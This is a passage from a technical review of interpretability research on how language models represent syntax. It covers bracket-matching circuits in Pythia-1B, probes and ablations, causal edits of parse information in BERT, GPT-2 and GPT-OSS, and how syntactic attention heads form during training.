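These prompts use only round brackets, so a model could match them with just a counter. In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) gave Pythia-1B strings with up to four bracket types, nested up to 16 deep, and tested which closing bracket it predicts. The model had been trained on a mixture of web text and code, and they didn't train it further.

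Its accuracy on closers is only about 60%, but this figure understates how well it matches brackets. Opening brackets make up 77% of its errors, and an opening bracket would have been legal at most of the scored positions. When Ji and colleagues compared only the four closers, the model ranked the right one first 86% of the time.

They deleted each of the model's 144 heads and MLPs in turn, and also worked in the other direction, restoring components to a damaged model until most of its performance came back. Using attention patterns, probes and patching, they then assigned 26 components to five stages:

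| Stage | Main components (layers counted from 0) |
|---|---|
| Encode the current bracket | the MLP and all eight heads in layer 0 |
| Update the stack | the MLPs in layers 1 to 5 and three heads |
| Read the type that must close next | five heads in layers 7, 9 and 14 |
| Turn the type into a closer | the MLP in layer 11 |
| Shape the final prediction | the MLPs in layers 13 to 15 |

For the second stage, they fitted a formula to the residual stream. Let σ(i) be the type of the bracket in slot i of the stack, counting from the bottom. With d brackets open, the part of the vector that depends on the stack is roughly

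b + Σ (o_i + e_{i,σ(i)}), summed over i = 1, …, d

where b is a constant, o_i marks slot i as occupied, and e_{i,σ(i)} records which type occupies it. After `([` the sum contains "round in slot 1" and "square in slot 2". After `[(` it contains "square in slot 1" and "round in slot 2". So the two vectors differ. With six slots and four types, the code takes up 24 directions.

Ji and colleagues then removed these directions from the outputs of the components in the second stage and tested the model on strings they hadn't used for the fit. In a separate test, they removed the three directions that distinguish the four closers in the model's output.

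| Directions removed | Accuracy on closers | Accuracy with equally many random directions removed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4% | – |
| Stack code, from five MLPs and three heads | 14.8% | 58.4–62.6% |
| Closer directions, from four MLPs and eleven heads | 39.3% | 60.4–61.8% |

This is the best causal evidence so far that a model trained on ordinary text uses something like a stack. Unlike the deletions by Sharma and colleagues, this one happens early, before the heads that fetch the bracket type.

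The model could still tell bracket types apart to some extent after its accuracy fell to 14.8%. The gap between the scores of the right closer and a randomly chosen wrong one shrank to 37% of its normal size. Accuracy makes the loss look more complete because the right closer must outscore every other token in the vocabulary, so a shift towards opening brackets also lowers accuracy.

The random control is also weaker than it could be. On a separate set of fully nested strings, the fitted stack code accounted for 8.1% of the variance in the residual stream at layer 5. Twenty-four random directions out of the model's 2,048 dimensions would account for about 1.2% on average. Jiang's control, which uses random directions matched for variance, would be a better comparison. Still, it's hard to believe that the mismatch in variance alone explains a difference of more than 40 points.

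### Does the code hold the whole stack?

A model needs only the top of the stack to close the next bracket. Ji and colleagues trained linear probes at layer 5 to read each slot of the stack, and the results for slot 1, the outermost open bracket, suggest that the model keeps more than the top.

Slot 1 was occupied at 7,605 of the scored positions, and at 4,769 of these another bracket sat on top of it. A probe that always read the top correctly and guessed among four types the rest of the time would identify slot 1 in about

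(2,836 + 0.25 × 4,769) / 7,605 = 53%

of cases. The actual figure was 79.4%. The probe can therefore often read the type of a bracket that the model won't need until later. Accuracy fell for the higher slots, reaching 50.0% for slot 4.

Removing the stack code from layers 1 to 5 lowered the probes' scores to 45.2% for slot 1 and 20.5% for slot 4, while a random deletion lowered the score for any slot by at most 2.1 points. Ji and colleagues didn't train new probes on the altered activations, so by Jiang's argument the stack may still be readable in some other way.

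These results don't show that the model uses the buried slots, because the deletion removed all six slots at once. A more informative test would change only slot 1 from round to square while a square bracket is open above it. If the model uses the whole stored stack, the next closer should stay square and the one after it should change from round to square.

One of the most important heads for reading the bracket type, head 1 in layer 14, attends back to the opening bracket itself. But it gave its highest attention to the matching opener in only 17.6% of cases, averaged over distances of 2 to 24 tokens. In the small models that Sharma and colleagues trained, the corresponding head usually put nearly all of its attention on the matching opener.

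Ji and colleagues replaced the key at the matching opener with the key from the same position in another string, where the bracket was of a different type. The head's average attention to that position fell from 0.18 to 0.06, so its attention depends on the content at the opener and not just on a fixed distance.

Pythia-1B thus seems to do some of both. It records the stack at each token, and a later head also attends to the opening bracket. We can't tell from the deletion how much each route contributes, because it removed the stack code at every position. Removing the code only at the last token, and then only at the earlier ones, would show whether the model uses the record at the token where it was written or reads it from later tokens.

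### How the circuit formed

Pythia's developers released 154 snapshots of the model from different points in its training, which let Ji and colleagues follow the circuit as it developed. In the first snapshot, which had random weights, a linear probe at layer 2 already explained 86.4% of the variation in nesting depth on strings with two bracket types.

This supports the doubt about Tiwari and colleagues' depth probes, which had no untrained baseline. Much of the signal from such probes can come from the architecture.

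By contrast, a probe for the distance back to the most recent unmatched opener explained 3.4% of the variation at the start of training, 55.8% after 2,000 steps and 68.4% at the end, after 143,000 steps. A model needs something like this distance to find the right bracket, and evidently has to learn it.

The heads that helped the model choose the right closing bracket also changed during training. At step 1,000, deleting head 4 in layer 7 made the model's choices worse, while deleting head 2 or head 5 in that layer made almost no difference. By step 3,000, heads 2 and 5 both helped, and head 4 had begun to make the choices worse. In the final model, only head 2 still helped.

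Deleting heads one at a time can greatly understate their combined effect. At step 32,000, deleting all eight heads in layer 0 together reduced the score gap between right and wrong closers by 2.80, but the effects of deleting each head alone added up to 0.08.

In the final model, setting the outputs of all eight heads to zero reduced the gap by 1.78, from its normal 3.56. But when Ji and colleagues replaced each output with its average at that position over many strings, which also erases everything specific to the current string, the gap fell by only 0.14. Most of the damage from zeroing therefore came from removing a typical output that later layers depend on. What these heads compute about the particular brackets in the string, including any depth signal, hardly mattered for choosing the closing bracket.

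### Brackets in natural text

Ji and colleagues also tried the deletion on brackets in natural contexts, using the directions fitted to artificial strings. Accuracy on closers fell from 83.6% to 58.2%, compared with a fall from 60.1% to 20.9% on artificial strings of the same length. Removing the closer directions lowered accuracy by 6.8 points in natural contexts and 26 points on the artificial strings.

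So the model also uses the stack code in natural text, but depends on it less there than on artificial strings. This is as one would expect, since real brackets are mostly shallow and the surrounding words often show which bracket comes next. The sample is small (177 closing brackets) and has no random control. The components that mattered most on artificial strings also tended to matter in natural text (a rank correlation of 0.67), so the model probably uses many of the same components for both.

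### Different tasks, different mechanisms

It would be easy to conclude that these models solve the same problem in three ways. But the problems aren't the same:

| | Sparse Python model | Seven models from GPT-2 to CodeLlama | Pythia-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket types in the test | one | one | up to four |
| Possible answers | `]` or `]]` | one to four closers | any of the closing types |
| Least the model must know | whether the list is nested | the depth, up to 4 | the type on top of the stack |
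| Mechanism described | average and threshold | many heads and neurons of varying reliability | additive code for the stack |

Gao and colleagues found the simplest mechanism, an average, on the least demanding task. They didn't test their model on mixed brackets. An average can't distinguish `([` from `[(`, so if the model handles mixed brackets, it must also use another mechanism.

A single model could also use both a stack and many partial rules. Rai and colleagues measured only what each component adds directly to the scores of the closing tokens. Their method would not detect a stack encoded in the early layers, because such a stack would affect the answer only through later components.

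In the final stage of Pythia-1B, at least 11 heads and an MLP push towards the right closer, while the last three MLPs on average push against it. Removing the closer directions from any one of those three raised accuracy by 2.5 to 2.8 points. This looks much like the interference that Rai and colleagues found in a larger related model, except that Pythia-1B also contains a record of the stack.

### Longer and deeper nesting in larger models

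The models in these studies are small or a few years old. Nobody has traced the same mechanisms in the largest current models, for which the only evidence is behavioural. Most of the evidence comes from open models.

Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, asked five models from the DeepSeek-R1-Distill family, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, whether bracket strings were properly nested. The strings had between 2 and 500 symbols, and the models could reason in writing before answering. Accuracy fell with the length n roughly as

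p(n) = p_∞ + (p_0 − p_∞) e^(−n/ν)

where p_0 is the accuracy on the very shortest strings, p_∞ is the level it sinks to, and ν sets how fast it gets there. Guessing is right half the time if the two answers are equally common. With p_0 = 1, p_∞ = 0.5 and an invented ν of 100, a model would be right 68% of the time at 100 symbols and 52% at 300. Larger models had a larger ν, but it grew more slowly than the number of parameters.

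These models date from early 2025 and much stronger ones exist now, so the curve doesn't show the limit of what language models can do. It also tracks length rather than depth, and the two tend to rise together in random strings. The curve reveals little about internal stacks, because a model that reasons in writing can keep the stack in its own text by listing the open brackets as it goes and reading the list back.

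In *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested how depth affects the accuracy of eight open-weight models on nested tool calls, where the result of one call is the input to another. At a depth of 8, the models were right between 1% and 15% of the time. When the researchers split the task so that each call to the model dealt with one level, accuracy rose to between 43% and 99%.

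Zhang and colleagues connect this to a limit on how many levels of nesting a fixed number of layers can resolve in one pass, though their theory assumes that limit without proving it. Splitting the task also gives the model shorter inputs and the intermediate results, and either would help even a model with a working stack.

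## Does editing a sentence's stored syntax change what the model predicts?

Editing a sentence's stored syntax is a better test of whether the model uses it than deleting a depth signal. Deletion can only make the model worse, and many other kinds of damage do that too. With an edit, researchers can take a sentence with two parses that fit different words, change the activations from one parse to the other, and check whether the prediction changes to the matching word. Random damage is unlikely to cause that change.

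Some studies of natural language edit the whole tree, changing all the word vectors until a probe decodes a different parse from them. Others edit a single feature, such as whether a word is inside a relative clause (a clause that describes a noun, like "who went to the store" in "the chef who went to the store"). The difference matters because a model could use a few such features without using a tree.

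### From "was" to "were"

Tucker, Qian and Levy (2021), in *What if This Modified That?*, edited whole trees in BERT-large, using sentences in which one hidden word settles the parse. An example is "The woman saw the boy and the dog … falling". If the hidden word is "was", the woman saw the boy, and the dog was falling. If it is "were", she saw that both were falling. Under Universal Dependencies, the two readings give these tree distances:

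| Pair | With "was" | With "were" |
|---|---|---|
| saw – boy | 1 | 2 |
| boy – dog | 3 | 1 |
| boy – falling | 2 | 1 |
| dog – falling | 1 | 2 |

Tucker and colleagues trained distance probes on each layer. They then froze the probe and BERT, and adjusted the word vectors until the probe's distances matched the chosen tree.

Suppose the probe reads a single coordinate, with "boy" at 1.6 and "dog" at 0 (invented numbers). Their squared distance is 2.56, but in the "were" tree it should be 1. Gradient descent moves the two points towards each other in proportion to the gap between them. With a step size of 0.05, each moves by 2 × 0.05 × 1.6 = 0.16, which reduces the squared distance to 1.64. A second step reduces it to 1.05. The real procedure adjusts the vectors to fit all the word pairs at once and stops when the fit no longer improves.

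BERT's remaining layers then run on the edited vectors and predict the hidden word. The researchers looked only at "was", "is", "were", "are" and "as", and rescaled their probabilities to add up to 1. With invented probabilities, a successful edit towards the "were" tree would look like this:

| | "was" or "is" | "were" or "are" | "as" | Plural share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.02 | 27% |
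| After the edit | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.02 | 43% |

On 243 sentences of this form, edits towards the plural tree raised the plural share at layers including 6 to 14. At layers 4 to 21, they raised it more than edits towards the singular tree did. This second comparison is more convincing because both edits disturb BERT in the same way and differ only in the target. Sentences like "When the dog scratched the vet … ran", where the hidden word can be an adverb or a new subject, gave similar results.

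Edits made with a depth probe had no consistent effect, possibly because a word's depth in the syntax tree gives little information about which words it is linked to. When the parse changes from one that fits "was" to one that fits "were", "boy" and "dog" both move one level deeper, but this doesn't show that they now form a pair.

The edits also failed on a version of BERT fine-tuned to answer questions. After a sentence like "The girl saw the boy with the telescope", the model had to answer who had the telescope. Which layer the researchers edited affected its answer more than which tree they chose.

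The main objection to the positive result is that the edit may have changed more than the tree. BERT could store "plural verb" in the vector at the hidden word, and the probe could use that as a clue to the parse. Pushing the vectors towards the "were" tree would then write "plural" into that vector, and BERT would predict "were" without using a tree. This is harder to rule out because the results for the reported layers come from the most flexible probe, a three-layer network with 1,024 hidden units. BERT-large's vectors also have 1,024 dimensions, so this probe's gradient could change them in almost any direction. Edits made with the linear distance probe had weaker effects.

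### Moving a verb into a relative clause

Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*, changed a single feature and took precautions against this kind of leak. They tested BERT on sentences like "The skater that the officers love … happy", where it must choose between "is" and "are". The hidden verb is outside the relative clause, so it should agree with "skater". If BERT represented the verb as inside the clause, the model should make it agree with "officers" instead.

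To find the feature, they trained linear classifiers to tell words inside relative clauses from words outside them, using iterative nullspace projection to collect eight directions. They used only past-tense verbs, which rarely show number in English, so the directions were unlikely to encode singular and plural. The same words also appeared both inside and outside relative clauses. For example, "book" is inside one in "My cousin that liked the book hated movies" but not in "My cousin liked the book and hated movies".

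The researchers then changed the vector at the hidden verb only along these eight directions. Suppose its component along one of them is −0.5, where negative means "outside". To encode "inside", they would flip the sign and multiply by four, giving +2. To encode "outside" more strongly, they would keep the sign and multiply by four, giving −2.

In BERT-base, the "inside" edit raised the probability of the wrong verb form by up to 14 percentage points, from about 8%. The "outside" edit lowered it by at most 2 points, but there was little room for improvement. Among sentences that BERT had originally got wrong, the "outside" edit lowered the error by up to 16 points.

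The edit should make no difference when the two nouns have the same number, as in "The skater that the officer loves". It made no significant difference there, or in sentences without a relative clause, so the result is hard to explain as general damage to agreement. Directions learned from one type of relative clause also worked on other types, though less well.

Only edits in the middle layers had the predicted effect, although probes could read the feature accurately at every layer. This suggests that models trained on ordinary text can also contain readable structure that they don't use. But Ravfogel and colleagues warn that a failed edit doesn't prove that a layer's information goes unused, because the edits are linear and BERT's layers are not.

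The factor of four is a more serious concern because it may push the vectors beyond anything BERT normally produces. When the researchers applied the same procedure to ten random sets of directions, the changes were small and didn't match the predictions. But activations probably vary less along random directions, so multiplying by four makes a smaller edit there. Jiang's matched random directions would be a stricter control here too. Still, the size of the edit alone wouldn't explain why errors rose only where the two nouns differed in number.

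### An unfinished parse in GPT-2

BERT processes the whole sentence at once, but most current language models predict each word from only the words before it, so a probe for the complete tree doesn't suit them. In *Probing for Incremental Parse States in Autoregressive Language Models*, Eisape, Gangireddy and colleagues (2022) therefore trained probes on GPT-2 to predict the steps of a parser that works from left to right.

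The parser keeps a stack of partial trees. At each step it either links the top two, in one direction or the other, or moves on to the next word. After "Even though the band left the party", the critical decision is whether to link "party" to "left" as its object. If the parser links them, the main clause still needs a subject. If it doesn't, "the party" can be that subject, and "went on" is a good continuation.

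The researchers repeatedly nudged GPT-2's vectors in the direction that made the probe assign a higher probability to one of these parses. The matching continuations became more likely, and the effect was greatest at layer 2 of the small GPT-2. There, they say, continuations like "went on" became about eight times as likely. They also give this increase as 3 nats, which would be about twenty times. (Eight times is 3 bits, so one of the two figures is probably a slip.)

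Eisape and colleagues describe the effects as small in absolute terms. Any particular continuation is improbable, so an eightfold increase might take it from 0.01% to 0.08%. The edits didn't have the expected effect on continuations that fit both readings or neither. Only one of the three types of probe worked, a small neural network that uses the top two words on the parser's stack. A probe based on tree distances and one without a stack both failed.

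The edit is evidence that GPT-2's word vectors carry information about whether "party" belongs with "left", and that GPT-2 uses this information. It isn't evidence that GPT-2 stores a stack, because in this experiment the parser keeps the stack and GPT-2 only supplies the vectors. The researchers nevertheless take the successful probe as a sign that GPT-2's syntax is stack-like.

### Garden-path sentences: two readings at once?

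Sentences like this first suggest one parse and then turn out to have another. Psychologists call them garden-path sentences and use them to study whether people consider one parse at a time or several. Hanna and Mueller asked the same question about language models, mainly Pythia-70M, in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024).

The fragment "After the politician signed the bill" can continue with a comma, which implies that the politician signed the bill, or with "was", which implies that "the bill" starts the main clause. Hanna and Mueller used sparse autoencoders to find features that affected the model's choice between the two, and labelled them by hand. Most of these features only detected particular words, such as "the", but some in the upper layers responded to subjects, objects or the ends of subordinate clauses.

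They then switched features on or off while the model was running. At "bill", they turned the subject features on and the object features off, and they moved the end-of-clause signal from "bill" back to "signed". Pythia normally gives the comma a higher probability than "was" here, but the edit made "was" more likely. For "The guitarist knew the song", where "was" is normally more likely than a full stop, the opposite edit made the full stop more likely. Changing the same number of random features had no effect.

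A few grammatical features can reverse the model's preference, but they don't fully explain it. Hanna and Mueller measured how well all the features they had found, taken alone, reproduce the full model's preference, where 1 is a perfect score. The features scored 3.48 for the first type of sentence and 0.20 for the second, and getting close to 1 would have required many hundreds of features. The edits were also strong, setting features to 2.0 when their average values in unedited ambiguous sentences were between 0.27 and 0.41.

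At least some ambiguous sentences must activate features for both readings, because more than half of the features in each set were active on average. If every sentence activated only one set, the two shares couldn't add up to more than 100%. A parser-style probe like Eisape and colleagues' also gave both readings a substantial probability at every layer except the last. Hanna and Mueller point out that a model can represent both readings without recognising that the sentence is ambiguous.

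It's less clear whether models revise a parse that turns out to be wrong. A model that reads from left to right can't go back and change the vectors of earlier words. But when Eisape and colleagues applied the structural probe to GPT-2, they noticed that the probe's tree can change anyway. Before the model reads "went", the tree links "party" to "left". The vector for "went" is closer to "party" than the vector for "left" is, so the spanning tree drops that link, even though the vectors for "party" and "left" haven't changed. This shows how a later word could cancel a link, but only in the tree that the probe recovers.

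Hanna and Mueller used follow-up questions to test whether models revise their first reading of a sentence. People who read "The boy fed the chicken smiled" often say that the boy fed the chicken, although the sentence means that someone fed the boy. Pythia-70M couldn't answer such questions, so Hanna and Mueller used the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, which answered correctly 83.3% of the time for one type of garden-path sentence and 70.9% for the other.

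The features behind these answers barely overlapped with those that had determined the next word (0% and 0.2%). Editing the earlier subject and object features also changed the answers very little. If Gemma had repaired its first parse, it should have relied on those earlier features. If it had parsed the sentence again, new grammatical features should have appeared, but the most influential features mostly just favoured "yes" or "no".

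The study therefore found no revision of either kind. I wouldn't conclude much from that, given how incomplete these sets of features are.

### Learning the edit from its effect

All of these edits rely on a tool that researchers first trained to read or reconstruct the activations. Distributed alignment search instead learns an edit from its effect on the prediction. *CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) compared this method with others on 29 grammatical tasks, using Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

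The method needs pairs of sentences that call for different next words, such as "The author near the senators", which needs "is", and "The authors near the senators", which needs "are". Call a vector from the first sentence b (the base) and the corresponding vector from the second s (the source). With a direction a of length 1, the edited vector is

b + (s·a − b·a) a.

This gives b the same component along a that s has and leaves everything perpendicular to a unchanged. For example, if a = (0.6, 0.8), b = (2, 1) and s = (3, 4), then b·a = 2 and s·a = 5, so the edit adds 3a to b, giving (3.8, 3.4). Training keeps the language model frozen and adjusts a until the model predicts "are" for the edited first sentence.

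Arora and colleagues measure an edit's success by how far it shifts the odds between the two words, on a logarithmic scale. If "is" is four times as likely as "are" before the edit and a quarter as likely afterwards, the odds have changed by a factor of 16, and the score is ln 16, or about 2.8.

A method that trains on the desired output could succeed simply by learning to force it. To check this, they borrowed the idea of a control task and replaced the correct words with arbitrary ones, so that the edit had to produce "dog" or "give". Selectivity is again the difference between the two scores. The results for the 1-billion-parameter Pythia were:

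| How the direction was chosen | Score | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| Distributed alignment search | 10.74 | 3.34 |
| Linear probe | 3.66 | 4.24 |
| Difference between the two averages | 3.17 | 3.09 |
| At random | 0.03 | 0.04 |

Distributed alignment search has by far the largest effect, but it's also good at making a model predict arbitrary words, and the linear probe is more selective. Distributed alignment search even had an effect on a newly initialised model, which can't have learned any grammar. A large effect from this method is therefore weak evidence without a control.

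The linear probe in the second row was trained only to tell the two kinds of sentence apart, without using the model's predictions. Yet changing the activations along its direction shifted the odds by a factor of almost 40 on average, while random directions had almost no effect. So for simple two-way grammatical features like these, the direction a probe finds is at least partly one that the model uses.

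### One edit for questions, relative clauses and clefts

One way to guard against forced outputs is to learn the edit on one kind of sentence and test it on another. Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, did this for sentences in which a word at the front belongs in a gap later on. In "I know who the man liked", "who" is the object of "liked", so nothing should follow the verb. Four of their seven constructions were:

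| Construction | With a gap | Without a gap |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded question | I know who the man liked (.) | I know that the man liked (him) |
| Relative clause | The boy who the man liked (was) | The boy and the man liked (him) |
| Cleft | It was the boy that the man liked (.) | It was clear that the man liked (the boy) |
| Pseudo-cleft | Who the man liked (was) | That the man liked (it) |

Linguists have long argued that these constructions share an underlying structure, although they look different. If a model treats them alike, an edit that adds a gap to one should add a gap to the others.

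The researchers learned directions from six constructions at a time and tested them on the seventh. In the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia, the edits carried over to the seventh construction much better than to two controls, at every position in single-clause sentences. One control was subject–verb agreement, which also links distant words but has no gap. The other compared verbs that need an object with verbs that don't, as in "some man liked (him)" and "some man ran (.)". This second control uses the same output words as the real task, so an edit that only made a full stop more likely should have worked there too.

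However, the shared feature isn't fully abstract. Edits learned from "who" worked less well on "what", even within one construction, although the grammar here is the same for people and things. The edits also carried over poorly to sentences with an extra clause. Their effect was strong at the first few words, which are the same with or without the extra clause, then fell at the first verb and recovered only at the last verb.

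Edits learned from common constructions also tended to work on rarer ones. Boguraev and colleagues suggest that models don't see rare constructions often enough to develop separate mechanisms for them. This explanation is tentative because it rests on only seven constructions, and there are exceptions. For example, relative clauses are the most common of the seven, but edits learned from them transferred rather poorly.

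Similar vectors could still come from different parts of the network. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (Kumon and Yanaka, 2026) therefore used activation patching, which involves no training, on individual attention heads. In Pythia-1B, the same few heads mattered at the last word in all seven constructions, particularly heads 5 and 6 in layer 7 and head 2 in layer 9. Early layers process the word at the front, and these heads carry the information to the verb. Control sentences about capital cities, which also need information from an earlier word, gave a different pattern.

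They found no such shared mechanism for words like "any" and "ever", which need a suitable context. "No student has ever" is fine, but "The student has ever" isn't. Negation, questions and superlatives can all provide that context, but different components mattered for each. This makes the result for gaps more credible, because it shows that the method doesn't always find a shared mechanism.

Kumon and Yanaka also found that distributed alignment search gave unstable results on sentences with new vocabulary, while patching gave consistent ones. When they amplified the components that patching had identified, the models became better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones.

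### The same edit in other languages

*Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an edit learned in one language works in another. It used 15 languages, though not all in every test, and four models with 1 to 3.4 billion parameters. The tests covered subject–verb agreement, the gender of pronouns ("Mary lied because she") and object gaps in embedded questions. In the agreement test, if the edit transfers, a direction learned from "The man near the cabinet" and "The men near the cabinet" should switch the Italian verb between "è" and "sono".

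The edits transferred significantly better between languages than to arbitrary output words or to the other two grammatical tasks. Transfer was stronger between languages with similar grammars at every position the researchers tested in all three tasks. Shared language family was a less reliable predictor of transfer.

The sentences were close translations of one another, so the edits might depend on matching words rather than shared grammar. However, the edits for agreement and gaps also worked with grammatical output words not used to train them. There was no equivalent check for pronouns. The link with grammatical similarity is harder to interpret, because languages with similar grammars, such as Italian and Spanish, often also share vocabulary and spelling.

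### Moving phrases in GPT-OSS

Turning one feature on or off can't show whether a model represents how a whole sentence fits together. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) used edits that move words and phrases to new places in the sentence. They tested these edits on GPT-OSS, a 20-billion-parameter model from OpenAI.

They describe a sentence as a set of words (fillers), each paired with a position (its role). "Cats chase dogs" consists of "cats" as subject, "chase" as verb and "dogs" as object. Each word i has a vector f_i and its role a vector r_i, and the model's activation should be close to

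W (Σ f_i ⊗ r_i) + b,

where f ⊗ r is the table of all products of a number in f with a number in r, and W and b are the same for every sentence. A plain sum of word vectors couldn't distinguish "cats chase dogs" from "dogs chase cats", but this sum can, because each word comes with its role.

The researchers fitted these vectors to GPT-OSS's activations while it performed tasks such as putting a sentence into the passive or changing its tense, then used them to edit the activations. To move "polite" in "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they subtracted the part for "polite" as an adjective of the object and added the part for it as an adjective of the subject. GPT-OSS should then respond as if its input were "The polite economists stopped the tourists".

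Over 31 types of edit, including some in arithmetic, logic and code, the output was right 90.3% of the time on average. These are the results for moving a phrase from the object to the subject while GPT-OSS changed the tense:

| Phrase moved | Correct outputs |
|---|---|
| Adjective | 98.0% |
| Prepositional phrase | 89.2% |
| Relative clause | 95.8% |

In the researchers' example, moving a relative clause also required one of its verbs to change from singular to plural, and GPT-OSS made that change.

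These figures are less conclusive than they look. GPT-OSS's activations at each word also depend on the earlier words, so a full edit changes the vectors at many words and in every layer. If the fitted vectors are accurate, the edited activations are close to those GPT-OSS would have had for the other sentence. It would then produce the other sentence's output regardless of the mechanism it used. The fit was very good, as replacing GPT-OSS's activations for the input with the approximation lowered its accuracy by at most 2.36 percentage points on any task.

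A more informative test compares edits that follow sentence structure with edits that follow only word order. In the passive and tense tasks, the structural edits had high accuracy and the word-order edits had low accuracy. When the researchers edited only the vectors at a single word, changing that word's place worked much less well, but replacing it with another word still worked nearly as well. Structure therefore seems to be more spread out over the sentence than word identity is.

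McCoy and colleagues found the opposite pattern at the full stop after a sentence. In seven language models, including GPT-OSS, roles based on word order described the vector there much better than syntactic roles did. This test trained a separate network to reconstruct the sentence from the vector, so it shows what the vector contains, not what the models use. Still, a model evidently doesn't represent a sentence the same way everywhere. The passive and tense tasks may also encourage a structural representation, because GPT-OSS can't do them reliably without identifying subjects and objects.

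### Whole trees or single features?

There is good evidence, from several methods and many models, that models use single grammatical features. In the best experiments, researchers also predicted where an edit should have no effect. When Ravfogel and colleagues changed the relative-clause feature, errors rose only in sentences where the two nouns differed in number. When Boguraev and colleagues added a gap in English, the same edit worked across constructions but not on the controls.

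The evidence that models use a whole tree is much weaker, partly because any edit to the tree also changes single features. To choose between "was" and "were", BERT only needs to represent whether the subject is "the dog" or "the boy and the dog". A model that stored only this feature, and no distances, could respond to Tucker and colleagues' edit in the same way. Reliance on single features would also fit Agarwal and colleagues' finding that models with better trees don't reliably have better grammar.

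GPT-OSS comes closest to an exception, because moving a relative clause changes the roles of several words at once and the whole output changes accordingly. But a list of words labeled with roles such as "adjective of the object" is enough to describe sentences from a fixed set of patterns, and that list needn't contain the distances that a structural probe measures.

A better test would make one edit and check several predictions that depend on the same parse. After an edit from "was" to "were", the model should predict a plural verb and also answer "the boy and the dog" when asked who was falling. Both predictions should change if they come from one stored tree, but one could change without the other if they come from separate features. Hanna and Mueller's results for Gemma suggest that they come from separate features, because the features that determined the next word had little influence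 on the answers to later questions.

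## Does syntactic ability appear in training when the structure does?

The deletions and edits so far were all in models that had finished training. If a model uses its syntactic structure, its grammar should improve once that structure forms and get worse if something stops it from forming. Researchers can test both predictions by saving snapshots of a model during training and by changing what the training rewards.

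### Attention heads that connect syntactic neighbours

In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark et al. (2019) found attention heads in BERT that identify the direct objects of verbs, the determiners of nouns and the objects of prepositions with high accuracy.

To see when attention heads that track syntax form, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, trained BERT-base from scratch three times. In each attention head, they found, for each word, the other word with the largest attention weight to or from it, and checked whether that was the word's parent in the tree (its syntactic head). They then chose the best attention head for each grammatical relation and counted how many parents these heads identified in total.

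The score jumped about 20,000 steps into training and then levelled off. Accuracy on the minimal pairs in BLiMP took off shortly afterwards. To date these changes, Chen and colleagues looked for the step t at which a curve f bends upwards most sharply, which is where

[f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)]

is largest. If accuracy went from 52% to 53% to 63% at equal intervals (invented numbers), the value at the middle point would be 10 − 1 = 9.

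### Why the order of events isn't enough

The heads formed before BERT's grammar improved, as we would expect if BERT uses them for grammar. But between steps 20,000 and 30,000, BERT also became much better at predicting words in general and at most of the other language tasks the researchers fine-tuned it on, so some other change in that period could have produced both the heads and the better grammar. Across 25 public BERT models that differ only in their random starting points, Chen and colleagues found no correlation between how well the heads matched syntax trees and accuracy on BLiMP.

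A structure can also look unnecessary when it isn't, because the components that implement it can change during training. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, tracked subject–verb agreement in Pythia-1B and in ten training runs of Pythia-410M. The models learned agreement early, at first using a diffuse set of neurons, and the circuit kept shrinking and reorganising after the behaviour had stabilised. In Pythia-1B, two heads controlled agreement early in training and a different one controlled it later. Someone who looked only for the later head would wrongly conclude that the ability came before the structure. Ji and colleagues found that the heads that help the same model match brackets also change during training.

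The features that influence agreement also change during training. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) compared snapshots of Pythia-1B and found that the influential features early in training detected specific tokens or irregular forms such as "woman". By 4 billion training tokens, they included more abstract features, such as one for nouns that denote groups of people.

### Blocking the heads during training

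Chen and colleagues therefore trained BERT with a penalty on attention between words that are linked in the tree. They used an automatic parser to find the links in Wikipedia, and changed the training loss to

L = L_words + λ Σ γ(i, j),

where L_words is the usual loss for predicting hidden words and the sum runs over all linked pairs. The syntactic score of a pair is

γ(i, j) = max α_ij + max α_ji,

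where α_ij is the attention from word i to word j and each maximum is over every head in every layer. Suppose the largest weight from "keys" to "rust" in any head is 0.7 and the largest in the other direction is 0.5. Then γ is 1.2, and BERT can lower its loss by reducing either weight. A positive λ suppresses the heads, while a negative one promotes them.

| Penalty | Loss, 100,000 steps | BLiMP, 100,000 steps | Loss, 300,000 steps | BLiMP, 300,000 steps |
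|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.77 | 74% | 1.55 | 75% |
| Suppression throughout | 2.02 | 67% | 1.76 | 62% |
| Suppression for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% | 1.55 | 76% |
| Promotion throughout | 2.39 | 74% | 2.17 | 77% |

Guessing would score 50% on BLiMP, so after 300,000 steps the suppressed model's advantage over chance was about half the normal model's. The exact size of the effect is uncertain because each figure averages three runs and the differences are only about two standard errors.

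The damage from the penalty was largely specific to grammar, rather than a side effect of making BERT a worse model overall. In the table, the suppressed model predicted words as well after 300,000 steps as the normal model had after 100,000 (a loss of 1.76 against 1.77), but its BLiMP accuracy was 12 points lower. The promoted model had the highest loss of all, yet its BLiMP accuracy was normal.

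Removing a head from a finished model can do damage even if the model would have worked well without it from the start, because other components adapt to the head during training. In this experiment, the penalty applied throughout training, so the rest of the network could learn a substitute. BERT apparently didn't learn one that was as good for grammar.

However, the result is about what BERT needs to learn grammar, and a finished model might no longer use a structure it needed earlier. Suppression could also have had no effect even if a normally trained BERT relies on the heads, because the suppressed model could have found a good substitute.

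### What complicates the result

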